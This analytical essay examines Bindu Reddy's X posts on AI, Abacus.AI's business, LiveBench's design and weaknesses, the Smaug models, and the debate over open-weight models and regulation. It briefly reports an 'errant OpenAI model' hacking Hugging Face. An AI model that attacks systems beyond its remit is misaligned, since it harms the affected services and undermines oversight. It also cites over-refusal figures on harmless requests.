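# Bindu Reddy's X account and its commentary on AI

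## Who Bindu Reddy is and what the account contains

Bindu Reddy is the chief executive and co-founder of Abacus.AI, a software company in San Francisco, and runs the account @bindureddy on X, formerly Twitter. The account had about 190,000 followers in spring 2026. Reddy uses it to comment on new AI models, to argue that developers should publish their models for anyone to download, and to oppose both AI regulation and warnings that AI may cause a catastrophe. Abacus.AI sells access to many of the models that Reddy praises or criticises, so how the company makes its money is relevant to assessing these posts.

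### From Google Apps to Abacus.AI

Reddy was head of product for Google Apps from 2005 to 2009, according to the company's *About Us* page. Google Apps included Docs, Spreadsheets, Slides, Sites and the blogging service Blogger. Reddy later founded Post Intelligence with the engineer Arvind Sundararajan. It used deep learning, the technique behind today's language models, to help social-media influencers plan their posts and get more engagement. Uber bought Post Intelligence in 2017. Reddy then became general manager for "AI verticals" at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, where her organisation launched Amazon Personalize and Amazon Forecast, two services that let companies build their own deep-learning models.

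Other short biographies of Reddy add little confirmation because some reuse the company's text. TWIML AI's *Bindu Reddy* matches it nearly word for word. But VentureBeat independently reported the same outline in July 2020, including the AWS job, the sale to Uber and the founding of the new company in 2019. It also named Siddartha Naidu, a co-creator of Google's database service BigQuery, as a member of the founding team, but *About Us* now names only Reddy and Sundararajan as founders.

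The company began as RealityEngines.AI and took its present name in July 2020, in the announcement *RealityEngines.AI rebrands as Abacus.AI, announces Series A funding*. The company's list of coverage, *Press*, includes funding rounds from $5.25 million in June 2019 to $50 million in October 2021, which add up to about $90 million. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, is an investor, and Ram Shriram sits on the boards of both Google and Abacus.AI. In a June 2019 headline, though, Business Insider reported that Reddy had raised the money "to liberate AI from Big Tech's grip". ChatGPT did not exist then, and the company was working on tools that businesses could use to train their own models. So the hostility to concentration in AI expressed on the account is older than the product Abacus.AI now sells, although it suited the earlier product too.

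### Open-weight and closed models

Much of the commentary depends on the distinction between closed and open-weight models. A language model consists mostly of parameters, also called weights, which are billions of numbers adjusted during training until the model produces useful text. The developer of a closed model, such as OpenAI's GPT models or Anthropic's Claude models, keeps the weights on its own servers or a partner's. Customers send in text, get text back, and pay by the token, a chunk of text roughly the size of a short word. If the developer publishes the weights, the model is open-weight. Several of the best-known open-weight families, including DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi, come from Chinese companies.

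Once the weights are public, the developer can no longer recall the model or set the price of using it. Any company with enough hardware can host the model, and competition among hosts pushes the price towards the cost of computing. Users can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on their own data, and they can train it to stop refusing to answer.

An open-weight model can be free to download but too large to run at home. *Smaug Agentic 2.8T*, the download page for one of Abacus.AI's own open-weight models, gives commands for downloading and starting a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Even at half a byte per parameter, the model takes up 1.4 terabytes, far more than the memory of an ordinary computer. Most people who use the largest open-weight models will therefore still rent them, though they can choose the provider.

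Reddy usually calls these models "open source", a disputed term. Source code is the text that programmers edit and build a program from. Published weights are more like the finished program. They come without the training data, and often without the training code, so an outsider can alter the model but cannot recreate it. In *Episode 5*, a podcast episode from the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, one speaker explained why this is a problem for Debian, a free operating system. If the Debian community cannot reproduce a neural network on its own infrastructure, any Debian software that relies on the network is not self-contained. The Initiative later wrote a definition of open-source AI that also requires the training code and information about the data. Meta, which published the weights of its Llama models and called them open source,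 resisted the definition. The podcast Kabir's Tech Dives discussed the dispute.

In everyday usage, most people ignore this dispute. Fortune (2026), in an article on American companies' use of Chinese models, used "open-source" and "open-weight" almost interchangeably. Abacus.AI does the same on its page *Open-Source Generative AI*, where it commits to "open-source AGI" (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work). The company used the narrower term in the headline of its September 2026 press release, *Abacus.AI Launches the Smaug Line of Open-Weight Models* (2026). When Reddy calls a model "open source", "open-weight" is nearly always the accurate term.

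### What Abacus.AI sells, and which opinions help to sell it

The company's main product for individuals and small teams is ChatLLM, a $10-a-month subscription that gives access to more than 100 models, including the newest closed ones. *RouteLLM API* lists models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI alongside Kimi K3 and DeepSeek v4.1, under the slogan "Every provider, one bill". Subscribers can pick a model themselves or leave the choice to RouteLLM, a router, which is a program that examines each request and sends it to the model it rates best for the task. A request to summarise an email might go to a small, cheap model and a hard programming task to an expensive one.

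A company that sells access to AI models for a flat fee keeps whatever it doesn't spend on the models, and model prices vary widely. Vaughan-Nichols (2026), in *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead*, reported data from Vercel, a web-hosting company that also passes its customers' requests on to many AI models. In August 2026, open-weight models processed 56% of the tokens on that service but accounted for only 14% of the estimated spending. A token from a closed model therefore cost nearly eight times as much on average (86/44 divided by 14/56). The comparison is rough, because customers presumably gave the closed models harder work. Suppose Abacus.AI would spend $8 a month to answer all of a $10 subscriber's requests with closed models. At Vercel's ratio, the same number of tokens from open-weight models would cost about $1, leaving the company $9 instead of $2.

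The subscription terms also support this. According to *RouteLLM API Reference*, a subscription includes 20,000 credits, and each model call uses credits in proportion to its cost. Requests that let Abacus.AI's router choose the model are unlimited, and the company bears their cost. It promises no markup on the provider's price for closed models, but only the "best available rates" for open-weight ones. That wording leaves room for a margin, though nothing there shows that the company takes one. Cheap models make it easier to sustain offers like the one on an older help page, *How much is the ChatLLM subscription?*, which gave subscribers thousands of messages a month on leading closed models for the same $10, with limits for people who upload large files.

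Fortune (2026), in a separate article on routers, found that companies were buying them mainly to control the soaring cost of running models. "Let's solve the big bill," said David Ward, the president and chief architect of Salesforce. Customers would have no reason to pay for a router if one model were both the best and the cheapest at everything. The market for alternatives is small but growing. In the Fortune article on Chinese models, figures from the payments company Ramp show that 6.1% of businesses that spend money on AI paid for a platform serving open-source and Chinese-developed models in July 2026, up from 4.5% in January.

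Abacus.AI gains if people share Reddy's opinions that open-weight models have almost caught up, that different jobs call for different models, that the lead changes hands often, and that the top closed models cost too much. A sponsored article, KDnuggets' *Bindu Reddy*, lists Reddy's recommendations by use: Kimi and GLM for coding agents (models that carry out long programming tasks with tools and little supervision), DeepSeek for everyday questions, Qwen as a base for fine-tuning, and Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model from Anthropic, as the best overall. Anyone who accepts the list has a good reason to want a subscription that covers several providers. Abacus.AI also builds its Smaug models on DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi, as *Introducing the Smaug Line* explains, so a law restricting open-weight releases would directly reduce the supply of models it can build on. The company's RouteLLM, however,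 is proprietary, according to modelcompare.dev's *AI Model Intelligence*.

Reddy's praise for Opus 4.5 is harder to explain by commercial interest, because a reader persuaded by it could skip Abacus.AI and subscribe to Anthropic. KDnuggets quotes a post in which Reddy tries Kimi K2.5 and Qwen for a day and then returns to "my old faithful". Reddy also told White, in *Bindu Reddy, CEO of Abacus.AI*, that Opus 4.5 was the "go-to" for tasks that need the most reasoning and reliability. These remarks deserve somewhat more trust than praise for a cheap open-weight model, but I don't think the difference is large. Abacus.AI also sells access to Claude models, both remarks appeared in articles that promote the company, and Reddy immediately added to White that Opus was expensive.

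A claim like "open models have nearly caught up" therefore needs support from someone who does not profit from it. The favoured opinions may still be true, and Reddy may well have built the business because of them. The 2019 headline is some evidence that the opinions came first.

### The audience and the posts that spread

SuperX's *Get live statistics and analysis of Bindu Reddy's profile on X* recorded 192,376 followers and 17,589 posts on 12 April 2026. SuperX, an analytics service, had first counted 185,050 followers on 27 March. In June the news site Digg showed 247,000 "total followers" for Reddy. The account gained about 460 followers a day between SuperX's two counts, and at that pace it would have had roughly 229,000 by the end of June. Either growth sped up or Digg's total includes more than X followers. It is unclear which, so SuperX's number is safer for X alone. In April the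 profile advertised Abacus.AI as "your AGI control center"; by June it read "open source AI zealot".

Follower counts are a poor measure of what people saw. In the SuperX record, four posts passed 20 million views. The table compares them with the only post in that record that attacks AI regulation.

| Post | Date | Views | Likes | Views per like |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence of Elon Musk against "hate" over politics | 6 October 2024 | 51.5 million | 22,775 | 2,260 |
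| Complaint about CNN's coverage of Donald Trump | 19 November 2024 | 31.1 million | 18,654 | 1,667 |
| Praise of X as a "free speech public square" | 30 June 2024 | 26.3 million | 9,421 | 2,788 |
| Joke that AI's billions bought "beautiful cat videos" | 8 March 2025 | 24.6 million | 264,129 | 93 |
| Attack on India's approval rule for AI models | 3 March 2024 | 1.5 million | 5,136 | 297 |

The cat joke went viral in the ordinary way, with one like for every 93 views and more than 33,000 reposts. The three political posts each drew only one like for every 1,700 to 2,800 views, so X showed them to many people who did not respond. All three are from 2024, an American election year. One defends the owner of X, one praises X, and one complains about a television network. X's recommendation system or a repost from a very large account could have produced these numbers, and SuperX's data doesn't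 show which. Either way, 51 million views don't measure interest in what Reddy thinks about AI.

SuperX lists the account's sixteen most-liked posts, and none of them argues for open models or against AI regulation. Five are jokes or memes, such as a video that Reddy called the most accurate picture of machine-learning pipelines (26 July 2022). Three share or comment on company news: a deal between Apple and OpenAI, the failure of Apple's Vision Pro headset, and layoffs at Meta. Two recommend or offer teaching material on machine learning. Besides the three political posts, there is a defence of skilled immigration (25 December 2024), in which Reddy wrote that immigrants "helped build o1, Gemini, Claude, Abacus, etc." The remaining two are about AI's effects on work. Reddy wrote on 2 October 2024 that "It would be great for humanity if AI replaced doctors ASAP," and predicted on 30 May 2025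 that college will become obsolete. In the post about doctors, Reddy also complained of a system "rigged to restrict supply", but was criticising the medical profession, not AI law.

The post about India comes from a second list, apparently ranked by replies. It opens with "India just kissed its future goodbye!" and Reddy goes on to object that even a small open-source model would now need government approval. The post fell fewer than 400 likes short of the list of most-liked posts. Her policy arguments can therefore reach an audience of a million or more, though they are not what made the account widely seen.

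Reddy has also questioned whether the replies come from people. In July 2025 the account posted "Why do all my replies sound like bots?" and said that only "biological intelligence" should comment. The post drew 1,230 replies, but there is no way to know how many came from people.

### How much of the record survives

No complete public archive of the account has turned up. SuperX's two overlapping lists contain 25 different posts, about one in 700 of the account's total. The lists include only popular posts, so they are a poor guide to what Reddy posts on an ordinary day. A post with many views but few likes or replies would appear on neither list. SuperX also shows zero views for every post from 2021 and 2022, even one with more than 12,000 likes.

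Much of the rest comes from promotional articles. KDnuggets, a data-science site, labels its article "Sponsored Content". The article quotes about a dozen statements, several of them clearly posts, but gives no dates or links. One quotation, about the "consensus among credible AI researchers" on AGI, differs so much in tone from the others that it may not be a post. Abacus.AI lists the article on its *Press* page under 4 February 2026, alongside ordinary news coverage, and does not mark it as sponsored. White's interview appeared on the technology news site GeekWire as contributed content, with a disclaimer that the newsroom and editorial staff had no part in creating it. Such articles are decent evidence of what Reddy was happy to see published, but weak evidence that any of it is true. A sponsored profile is also unlikely to include its subject's failed predictions.

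The other available posts are scattered across news stories and newsletters, whose writers quoted them because they were striking or suited an argument. Reddy may have corrected or withdrawn some of these statements in posts that nobody quoted. Readers can therefore check a dated post against later events, but they cannot work out how often the account is right.

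## How the account judges new models and AI companies

In the surviving posts about model releases, Reddy announces a new model and quickly judges it, citing few numbers. On 17 April 2024 Reddy posted about VASA-1, a Microsoft Research system that turns one photograph and a voice recording into a video of a talking face. The post called it "The First AI-Generated Video That Looks Super Real" but conceded that Microsoft had probably cherry-picked its examples. SuperX recorded 2.9 million views for the post.

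### Kimi K2.5 and the return to Opus 4.5

The clearest example comes from early 2026, after the Chinese company Moonshot AI released the open-weight model Kimi K2.5. In a post quoted by KDnuggets, Reddy said that an "Open Source Tsunami" was real and that Kimi K2.5 was "The Best OSS Model In The World" (OSS means open-source software). The same post acknowledged a "considerable gap" between open and closed models, but said that "the trajectory is clear". Reddy then went back to Claude Opus 4.5 after a one-day trial.

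These statements are consistent, because a model can be the best of the open-weight ones and still not be the one Reddy wants to work with. But neither post names a test, task or score, so a reader can't tell what Kimi was best at or how large a gap counts as considerable. A day of use can reveal that a model gets stuck on long jobs, but it is too short to separate two models of similar quality, especially for someone used to one of them. KDnuggets gives the preference extra weight because Reddy "literally benchmarks AI models for a living", but Reddy cited a day of personal use and no benchmark.

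Neither of the quoted posts links to Abacus.AI's product. Another post in the same article comes closer to a sales pitch: "CANCEL ALL YOUR SAAS SUBSCRIPTIONS!" SaaS (software as a service) is software that customers rent online. Reddy tells readers to buy "a rock solid agentic platform" instead, which is the type of product Abacus.AI sells.

Reddy also finds it "annoying" to hear that language models need to be 100% correct. People make mistakes constantly, Reddy argues, and a model "VASTLY outperforms any human" once someone has automated and tested the task. Comparing models with people is reasonable, but the post gives no error rates for either.

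### How LiveBench scores models

Abacus.AI has a more systematic way to rank models. It sponsored LiveBench, a benchmark, or set of tasks for scoring and comparing models. Colin White and colleagues designed it to limit contamination (*LiveBench*, 2024), which occurs when a benchmark's questions or answers end up in a model's training data. The model can then reproduce answers it could not have worked out.

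Their main defence is to use recent material and keep replacing it. One task scrambles the sentences of plot summaries for films released after January 2024 and asks the model to restore the order. Another adds spelling mistakes to the abstracts of recent scientific papers and asks for a corrected copy with nothing else changed. Scripts generate other questions, such as logic puzzles about who in a row of people likes which food. Under the published policy, the team replaces a sixth of the questions each month, choosing mainly the oldest and easiest tasks, and keeps the new questions private for a month.

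Every LiveBench question has a known correct answer, and a program checks the model's response against it. Many other benchmarks use a second language model to grade responses. Colin White and colleagues tested that method by having GPT-4 Turbo grade answers to hard questions. It misjudged 42% of its own answers to the logic puzzles and 46% of those from Claude 3 Opus. Because LiveBench uses only questions with a definite answer, it cannot score open-ended work, such as writing a travel guide.

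The original version had 1,000 questions in 18 tasks, grouped into six categories: mathematics, coding, reasoning, data analysis, language and instruction following. Each answer scores between 0 and 1. The task score is the average over its questions, the category score is the average over its tasks, and the overall score is the average of the categories. Questions therefore differ in weight: the code-completion task had 50 questions and was one of two tasks in its category, so each question made up 1/600 of the overall score. A set of 100 generated mathematics problems was one of three tasks in its category, so each problem made up 1/1,800.

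LiveBench is still in use. *Position* (2026), a paper on the evidence behind claims of record performance, collected results for 58 models on 21 datasets from recent versions of the leaderboard. LiveBench now has seven categories, and the newest, agentic coding, tests models as coding agents. The two coding categories therefore make up two sevenths of the overall score, up from one sixth for coding in 2024.

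### Can LiveBench be gamed?

Abacus.AI has promoted LiveBench as the first benchmark for language models that "can't be gamed". The company's own *Open-Source Generative AI* uses the weaker but accurate term "contamination-limited".

Replacing questions limits how long a developer can benefit from memorised answers, because a model cannot have memorised a question written after its training ended. But only the newest sixth of the questions is private at any time, and anyone can train on the rest. Colin White and colleagues also admit that some questions were old from the start. Some coding problems dated from November 2023, and the team had only lightly reworded questions from a mathematics competition held that month. They conclude that "a limited fraction" of LiveBench had probably contaminated all recent models.

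Replacing LiveBench's questions does much less to counter practice on similar ones. A developer can generate thousands of logic puzzles like LiveBench's and train a model on them without seeing the real ones. The team considers this "fair game" in principle, as it would be for a student who works through past exam papers. To limit it, they withhold the code that generates the questions and make each new set harder. A model that has practised this way does solve the puzzles, but its score is a weaker guide to how it will handle an unfamiliar kind of problem.

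After two updates, the team found that model rankings had barely changed, with a correlation above 0.997 between consecutive versions. About five sixths of the questions were the same in each comparison, so the high correlation is weaker evidence than it looks.

Several of LiveBench's prompts also conflict with Reddy's own advice. They tell the model to guess if it doesn't know the answer, so a model that admitted it didn't know would lose points. Commenting on research by OpenAI, Reddy has argued that language models make things up partly because benchmarks reward guessing, and that developers should train them to say "I don't know" more often.

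Abacus.AI's account of who made LiveBench also needs correcting. The company has said Reddy worked on it with collaborators including "Yann LeCun's team at Meta". LeCun, a deep learning pioneer who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, is one of the paper's authors, but the paper lists him under New York University. Two of the lead authors have Meta email addresses in the April 2025 version, so Meta has some connection with the project, though the paper doesn't present it as the work of a Meta team.

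### Smaug, from 2024 to 2026

Abacus.AI also trains models that LiveBench ranks. Its first well-known model, Smaug-72B, was trained with a fixed version of a method called direct preference optimisation (DPO). In DPO, a developer gives the model pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected, and adjusts the weights to widen the gap between their probabilities. The gap can widen even while the preferred answer becomes less likely, if the rejected answer's probability falls faster. This tends to happen when the two answers are nearly identical, such as two solutions to a sum that differ in one digit.

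Abacus.AI's researchers published a fix, DPO-Positive, in 2024. Let *w* be the logarithm of the preferred answer's new probability divided by its old one, and let *r* be the same quantity for the rejected answer. Training tries to make the loss as small as possible:

DPO loss = −log σ(β(*w* − *r*))

DPO-Positive loss = −log σ(β(*w* − *r* − λ · max(0, −*w*)))

Here σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and β and λ are positive constants that the developer chooses. The added term is zero unless the preferred answer has become less likely than it was at the start. Suppose the preferred answer's probability halves and the rejected answer's falls to a tenth of what it was. Then *w* is −0.69, *r* is −2.30, and the difference is +1.61, which counts as progress under DPO. With λ set to 5, DPO-Positive subtracts 3.47 and gets −1.86, which is worse than the 0 it would get if training had changed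 nothing.

Abacus.AI made Smaug-72B by applying this method to Alibaba's Qwen-72B, according to LLM Reference's *Smaug Models by Abacus.AI*. The company still advertises Smaug-72B as the first open-source model to average above 80% on the Open LLM Leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Colin White and colleagues later described the leaderboard as prone to contamination because its questions were fixed and public. Their criticism applies to every high score on the leaderboard and is not evidence that Smaug-72B was trained on the answers.

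Abacus.AI revived the Smaug name for three open-weight models on 10 September 2026 (*Abacus.AI Launches the Smaug Line of Open-Weight Models*). The main technique has changed, and the company now fine-tunes existing open-weight models on records of agents completing real tasks, plus synthetic examples. The LiveBench scores below come from *Introducing the Smaug Line*.

| Model | Base model | Overall, base | Overall, Smaug | Agentic coding, base | Agentic coding, Smaug |
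|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaug Flash | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 74.2 | 77.4 | 46.8 | 61.1 |
| Smaug Mini | Qwen3.8 27B | 75.3 | 76.9 | 61.4 | 60.8 |
| Smaug Agentic | Kimi K3 | 79.2 | 79.5 | 62.2 | 64.6 |

Smaug Flash improved substantially, gaining 3.2 points overall, about two of them from agentic coding. Smaug Mini improved in most categories but slipped slightly in agentic coding, although the company markets the whole line for agents. Smaug Agentic is barely distinguishable from Kimi K3 and scores lower in four of the seven categories, but the company calls it the "clearest demonstration" of how its technique scales.

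The download page, *Smaug Agentic 2.8T*, discloses more. It describes the differences in benchmark scores as "small" and explains how the company got its scores. On DeepSWE, a test of long programming tasks, the company reports its top run. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, it fixed a fault that had made 12 of the 288 subproblems (4.2%) impossible to solve, then compared its result with the score Moonshot had already published for Kimi K3. If Moonshot used the unrepaired test, the fix alone could explain Smaug's 2.1-point lead.

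The better evidence comes from runs of both models under identical settings. Kimi K3 wrote more than 40,000 characters of reasoning on 13 of the 288 subproblems, and Smaug Agentic did so on seven. Reducing the number of these very long responses would save money for a company that charges a flat fee. Few people seem to have tried Smaug Agentic, though, as its page showed 117 downloads in the previous month.

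Another model in the line, Smaug-Uncensored, was trained not to refuse requests. Abacus.AI reports that refusals fell from 45.2% to 2.3% on a set of harmless requests that look risky. The company adds that the model has no hard limits, so anyone who offers it to the public needs a separate safety layer.

### Ranking, building and selling

Abacus.AI therefore ranks models, trains some of them, and sells access to many of the rest. Its page *Open-Source Generative AI* covers all three, describing "our leaderboard" below the Smaug models and above an offer for ChatLLM. Some of the same people have worked on both ranking and training, including Colin White, who is the first author of the LiveBench paper and a co-author of the DPO-Positive paper.

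Sceptics can rerun LiveBench because the team published the code, the models' answers and, after a delay, the questions. The early results also look fair. LiveBench's scores had a 0.91 correlation with those of Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. Abacus.AI's own model, Dracarys2, finished 14th of the 40 models in the main table, although the company could have chosen a test that favoured it more.

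This is a good defence against the charge of faking scores, but a weaker one against the charge of choosing favourable tasks, and the choice of tasks can reverse a ranking. In the figures on the Smaug download page, Kimi K3 beats OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by 62.2 to 56.2 on LiveBench's agentic coding category. On DeepSWE, GPT-5.6 Sol wins by 73.0 to 67.5, and it is also slightly ahead on Terminal-Bench, a test of work at a computer's command line. Even Qwen3.8 27B, small enough to run on a single graphics processor, outscores GPT-5.6 Sol in LiveBench's category. Nothing suggests that anyone designed the category to favour open-weight models, but a reader who checked only LiveBench would conclude that such models had overtaken a leading closed model at agentic coding, a conclusion that is good for Abacus.AI's business.

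Timing is another weakness. In September the company reported Smaug's scores on a question set released on 25 June, so the questions no longer seem to be replaced monthly. If the team still published new questions after a month, this set had been public for about six weeks when Smaug launched. Nothing suggests that Abacus.AI trained on it, but LiveBench's main safeguard had lapsed. Claims about Smaug are more reliable when they rest on a test that someone else built and ran.

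### Three posts about other companies

Reddy judges companies as readily as models, and these verdicts are easier to check. On 13 May 2024 the account reported that Apple and OpenAI had "apparently" closed a deal, and added that the "new Siri will be from OpenAI". The post drew almost five million views. There was a deal, but Reddy misdescribed it. In June, Apple announced features that ran mainly on its own models, and Siri could pass a question to ChatGPT if the user agreed. Reddy had also guessed that Apple "couldn't make it on its own", which proved more accurate. Apple's newest models are now based on a custom version of Google's Gemini.

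On 22 June 2024, Reddy asked, "Where is Google And Why Is It So Behind?" Reddy wrote that Google had a thousand times the resources of any start-up and had at one point hired 60% of all new PhDs in AI, but gave no source for either number. LiveBench's results support the complaint. In the LiveBench paper's main table, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released that week, scores 58.2, OpenAI's GPT-4o from May scores 52.6, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro scores 43.3. Gemini did relatively better on Chatbot Arena, and Colin White and colleagues suggest this may be because people liked its style.

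The gap closed within months. An experimental Gemini from November 2024 scored 56.0 in the same table, ahead of every version of GPT-4o but behind Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 models. By 6 October 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon was first in the overall index on Vals AI's *AI Benchmarks for Real-World Tasks* with 68.9%, ahead of Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 67.0% and GPT-6 Astra at 63.1%. Google has not dominated since. In November 2026, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra first on GDPx, a test of professional work in fields such as chip design and law, and called Google's Gemini 4 Neon an impressive improvement but "still overrated". Reddy's post described June 2024 reasonably well, but as a forecast it would have been wrong within months.

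Reddy announced layoffs at Meta before they had happened. On 19 August 2025 Reddy wrote that the company, "right after hiring a bunch of employees for $100M each", was "now laying off folks from the AI division!" Press reports that day said that Meta was reorganising the division and considering cuts, not that layoffs had begun. Meta did cut about 600 jobs there in October, but it spared the new group that held many of the expensive recruits, so the people who lost their jobs were mostly not the hires Reddy had mentioned.

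## The case for open models and against AI regulation

Reddy's opinions of particular models are part of a larger argument that developers should publish their models and governments should let them. Reddy made most of this argument in the 2026 interview with White, citing control, competition, rivalry with China and the failure of past safety warnings to come true. Some of these reasons are much stronger than others, and only the last bears directly on whether powerful open models are safe.

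### Control over prices and terms

The first premise of the case for open models is that a business that relies solely on closed models has to accept their providers' prices, terms of service and strategic decisions.

Premise 2: A business that has a model's weights can fine-tune the model, run it on its own machines and study its limits.

Conclusion: Businesses should not depend on closed models alone.

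Events in 2026 support this argument. *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake*, a June op-ed by Xu, describes a government order that barred foreign nationals anywhere from using Anthropic's most advanced models. Anthropic had also weakened its best model for customers who were using it to improve someone else's model. In another case, an errant OpenAI model hacked Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. According to *Open Source and Regulation Are Both Dangerous*, by ashrust, an American commercial model's safety restrictions prevented it from helping with the response, and a Chinese open-weight model resolved the problem.

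But having a model's weights doesn't entitle a company to later versions. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of the US House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China published a joint investigation into American companies' use of Chinese models. It found that new licences require some large commercial users of these models to negotiate separate agreements (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). The Chinese government has also reportedly considered restricting foreign access to the country's most advanced models. Switching models can be slow. The delivery company DoorDash estimated that it would need six months to replace one Chinese model inside a larger system, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). A company that adopts Alibaba's models to avoid Anthropic's prices can therefore end up depending on when Alibaba releases new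 ones.

Reddy partly concedes the point by telling businesses not to rely on a single provider, open or closed. A company could follow that advice by signing up with three closed providers. Open weights add a valuable fallback that no provider can withdraw. But this is advice for buyers and doesn't yet amount to an objection to regulation. A law could require safety tests before a model's release and still let companies download it afterwards.

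### Monopoly and the app stores

Premise 1: When a few companies control access to a technology they exploit it, as happened with mobile app stores.

Premise 2: Freely available models give developers a way around such companies.

Conclusion: Open models prevent a monopoly in AI.

The owner of an app store decides which apps phone users can easily install and takes a share of the sales. "Do we really want to repeat that mistake with AI?" Reddy asked White. Many American start-ups share this fear. *Startups urge Trump not to ban Chinese open-weight AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in July 2026 nearly 200 of them, along with the start-up investor Y Combinator, warned that a ban on Chinese open-weight models would kill hundreds of young companies and hand the market to Anthropic.

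The app stores, however, are a poor example for Reddy's side. Google publishes the core code of Android, its phone operating system, and Xu counts Android as a success for openness because it let many manufacturers compete before Apple could control the market. Yet publishing the code didn't stop Google from controlling the main app store on Android phones, where an American jury found in December 2023 that it held an illegal monopoly.

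Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, made a broader objection in an interview with the AI Now Institute, a research group. Whittaker said that open-source software arguably decentralised power but that open-source AI does not. The Smaug models illustrate one reason. Abacus.AI could modify Kimi K3 only because Moonshot had already trained it, and very few companies can afford to train a model with 2.8 trillion parameters.

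Reddy's claim holds in a narrower form. Open-weight models limit what closed providers can charge, as long as someone keeps paying to train good ones and give them away. Most of the developers now doing so are Chinese, and the House committees found that leading Chinese developers are sustaining heavy losses with help from state investment funds and subsidised computing. The cheap competition might end if the subsidies stopped.

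### Developers who build on Chinese models

Premise 1: Chinese labs publish strong models while the leading American labs keep theirs closed.

The second premise is that developers build on what is freely available, and that network effects (a product gaining value as more people use it) then favour the country that supplied it.

Conclusion: American labs must publish strong models or the United States will lose its lead in AI.

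In White's interview, Reddy says that losing that lead would make China the magnet for talent, weaken the dollar as a reserve currency, and hurt venture capital and the stock market. She goes further in KDnuggets, where she predicts that the dollar would stop being the reserve currency, the "entire VC and stock market ecosystem" would collapse, and China would become the sole superpower. She doesn't explain in either article how a lead in AI models supports the dollar, or how large the lead would have to be.

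The first premise is well supported. The House chairs start from the same observation, and found that American companies choose Chinese models because they are cheap, easy to customise and perform nearly as well as the best. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on American servers. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models. Both companies told investigators that they had paid the Chinese developers nothing, so sales figures would not include much of this use.

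Like Reddy, the chairs want an American alternative that companies can download and adapt, and they admit that none yet matches the Chinese models' mix of price, performance and flexibility. But they also recommend barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. Smalley (2026) reported in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that they compared the models to Huawei and ZTE network equipment, which American carriers bought because it was cheap. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove that equipment. In their press release, *Joint Investigation Report* (House Select Committee on China, 2026), the committees accuse China of trying to get American companies "addicted".

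The disagreement is about what China gains when Airbnb downloads Qwen for free. Reddy says it gains influence over developers. The chairs add that the models may behave in ways that ordinary tests miss, and that Chinese developers will later charge for what they now give away. They also found that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities that its developers extracted from American models by collecting their outputs. That finding is a problem for Reddy's remedy, because if outputs alone have helped Chinese labs this much, publishing the weights of the best American models would help them more.

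The network effects Reddy describes are also weaker for language models than for phones. Most models take in text and return text, which is why Abacus.AI can sell a router that moves requests between them. Some systems are harder to move, as DoorDash's six-month estimate shows, but a developer who builds on Qwen this year might still switch to an American model later.

IANS reported the committees' view that running Chinese models on American servers substantially reduces the risk of sending user data to China, which weakens the case for restrictions. A ban would also take cheap models away from American firms before a domestic replacement exists, while companies elsewhere kept using them. Xu wants the United States to fund open models at home instead. In September 2026, a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones advanced in Congress, according to The Star's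 *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

### GPT-2, GPT-3 and "too dangerous"

Premise 1: OpenAI refused to publish GPT-3 because it was "too dangerous".

Premise 2: Far more powerful models are now free to download, and they have caused no danger.

Conclusion: Warnings about open models are mistaken, and governments shouldn't restrict such models on the strength of them.

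Reddy made the argument most bluntly in a post that said "There has literally been no danger whatsoever!" KDnuggets reprinted the post without a date, but it begins "Three years ago" and OpenAI introduced GPT-3 in 2020, so Reddy probably wrote it in 2023, about the models of that year. Reddy repeated the argument to White in 2026, adding that "the sky hasn't fallen".

The history is partly wrong. The model that OpenAI famously declined to release was GPT-2. In February 2019 the company published a small version and held back the full 1.5-billion-parameter model because it feared that people would use it for fake news, impersonation and spam. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and admitted that it might not be the right one. Headline writers did much to turn this into "too dangerous to release". OpenAI published larger versions in stages and the full model that November. It had seen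 no strong evidence of misuse by then.

In June 2020 OpenAI offered GPT-3 only as a paid service. It said this was because sales would fund its research, few outsiders could run so large a model, and a service would let it cut off people who misused the model. A few months later OpenAI licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed in an email to the board on 1 October 2022 that the company give away a model with roughly GPT-3's abilities that could run on consumer hardware, before the start-up Stability or anyone else did. Altman wrote that this would discourage others from releasing similar models and make it "harder for new efforts to get funded". The email came out in the lawsuit Musk v. Altman, and Willison (2026) quoted it. OpenAI did not publish another open-weight language model until August 2025.

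The email supports Reddy's suspicion that commercial motives shaped OpenAI's decisions about openness. It also weakens the monopoly argument, because here the market leader saw a free model as a way to starve its competitors.

### Do harmless models make stronger ones safe?

People who predicted disaster from GPT-2 or GPT-3 were wrong, and that bears on whether to believe their next warning. "I was initially sympathetic to AI safety concerns," Reddy told White, explaining that this changed because the disasters had not arrived. No post from that earlier period has turned up, so it is unclear which concerns Reddy shared or when Reddy dropped them.

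The inference from there to the safety of future models is much weaker. Suppose someone gives even odds to the claim that a future open model will help a small group kill a great many people. A person who believes the claim would still be, say, 98% confident that GPT-3 would be harmless, and a person who rejects it might be 99% confident. Learning that GPT-3 was harmless therefore multiplies the odds by 98/99, which barely changes them.

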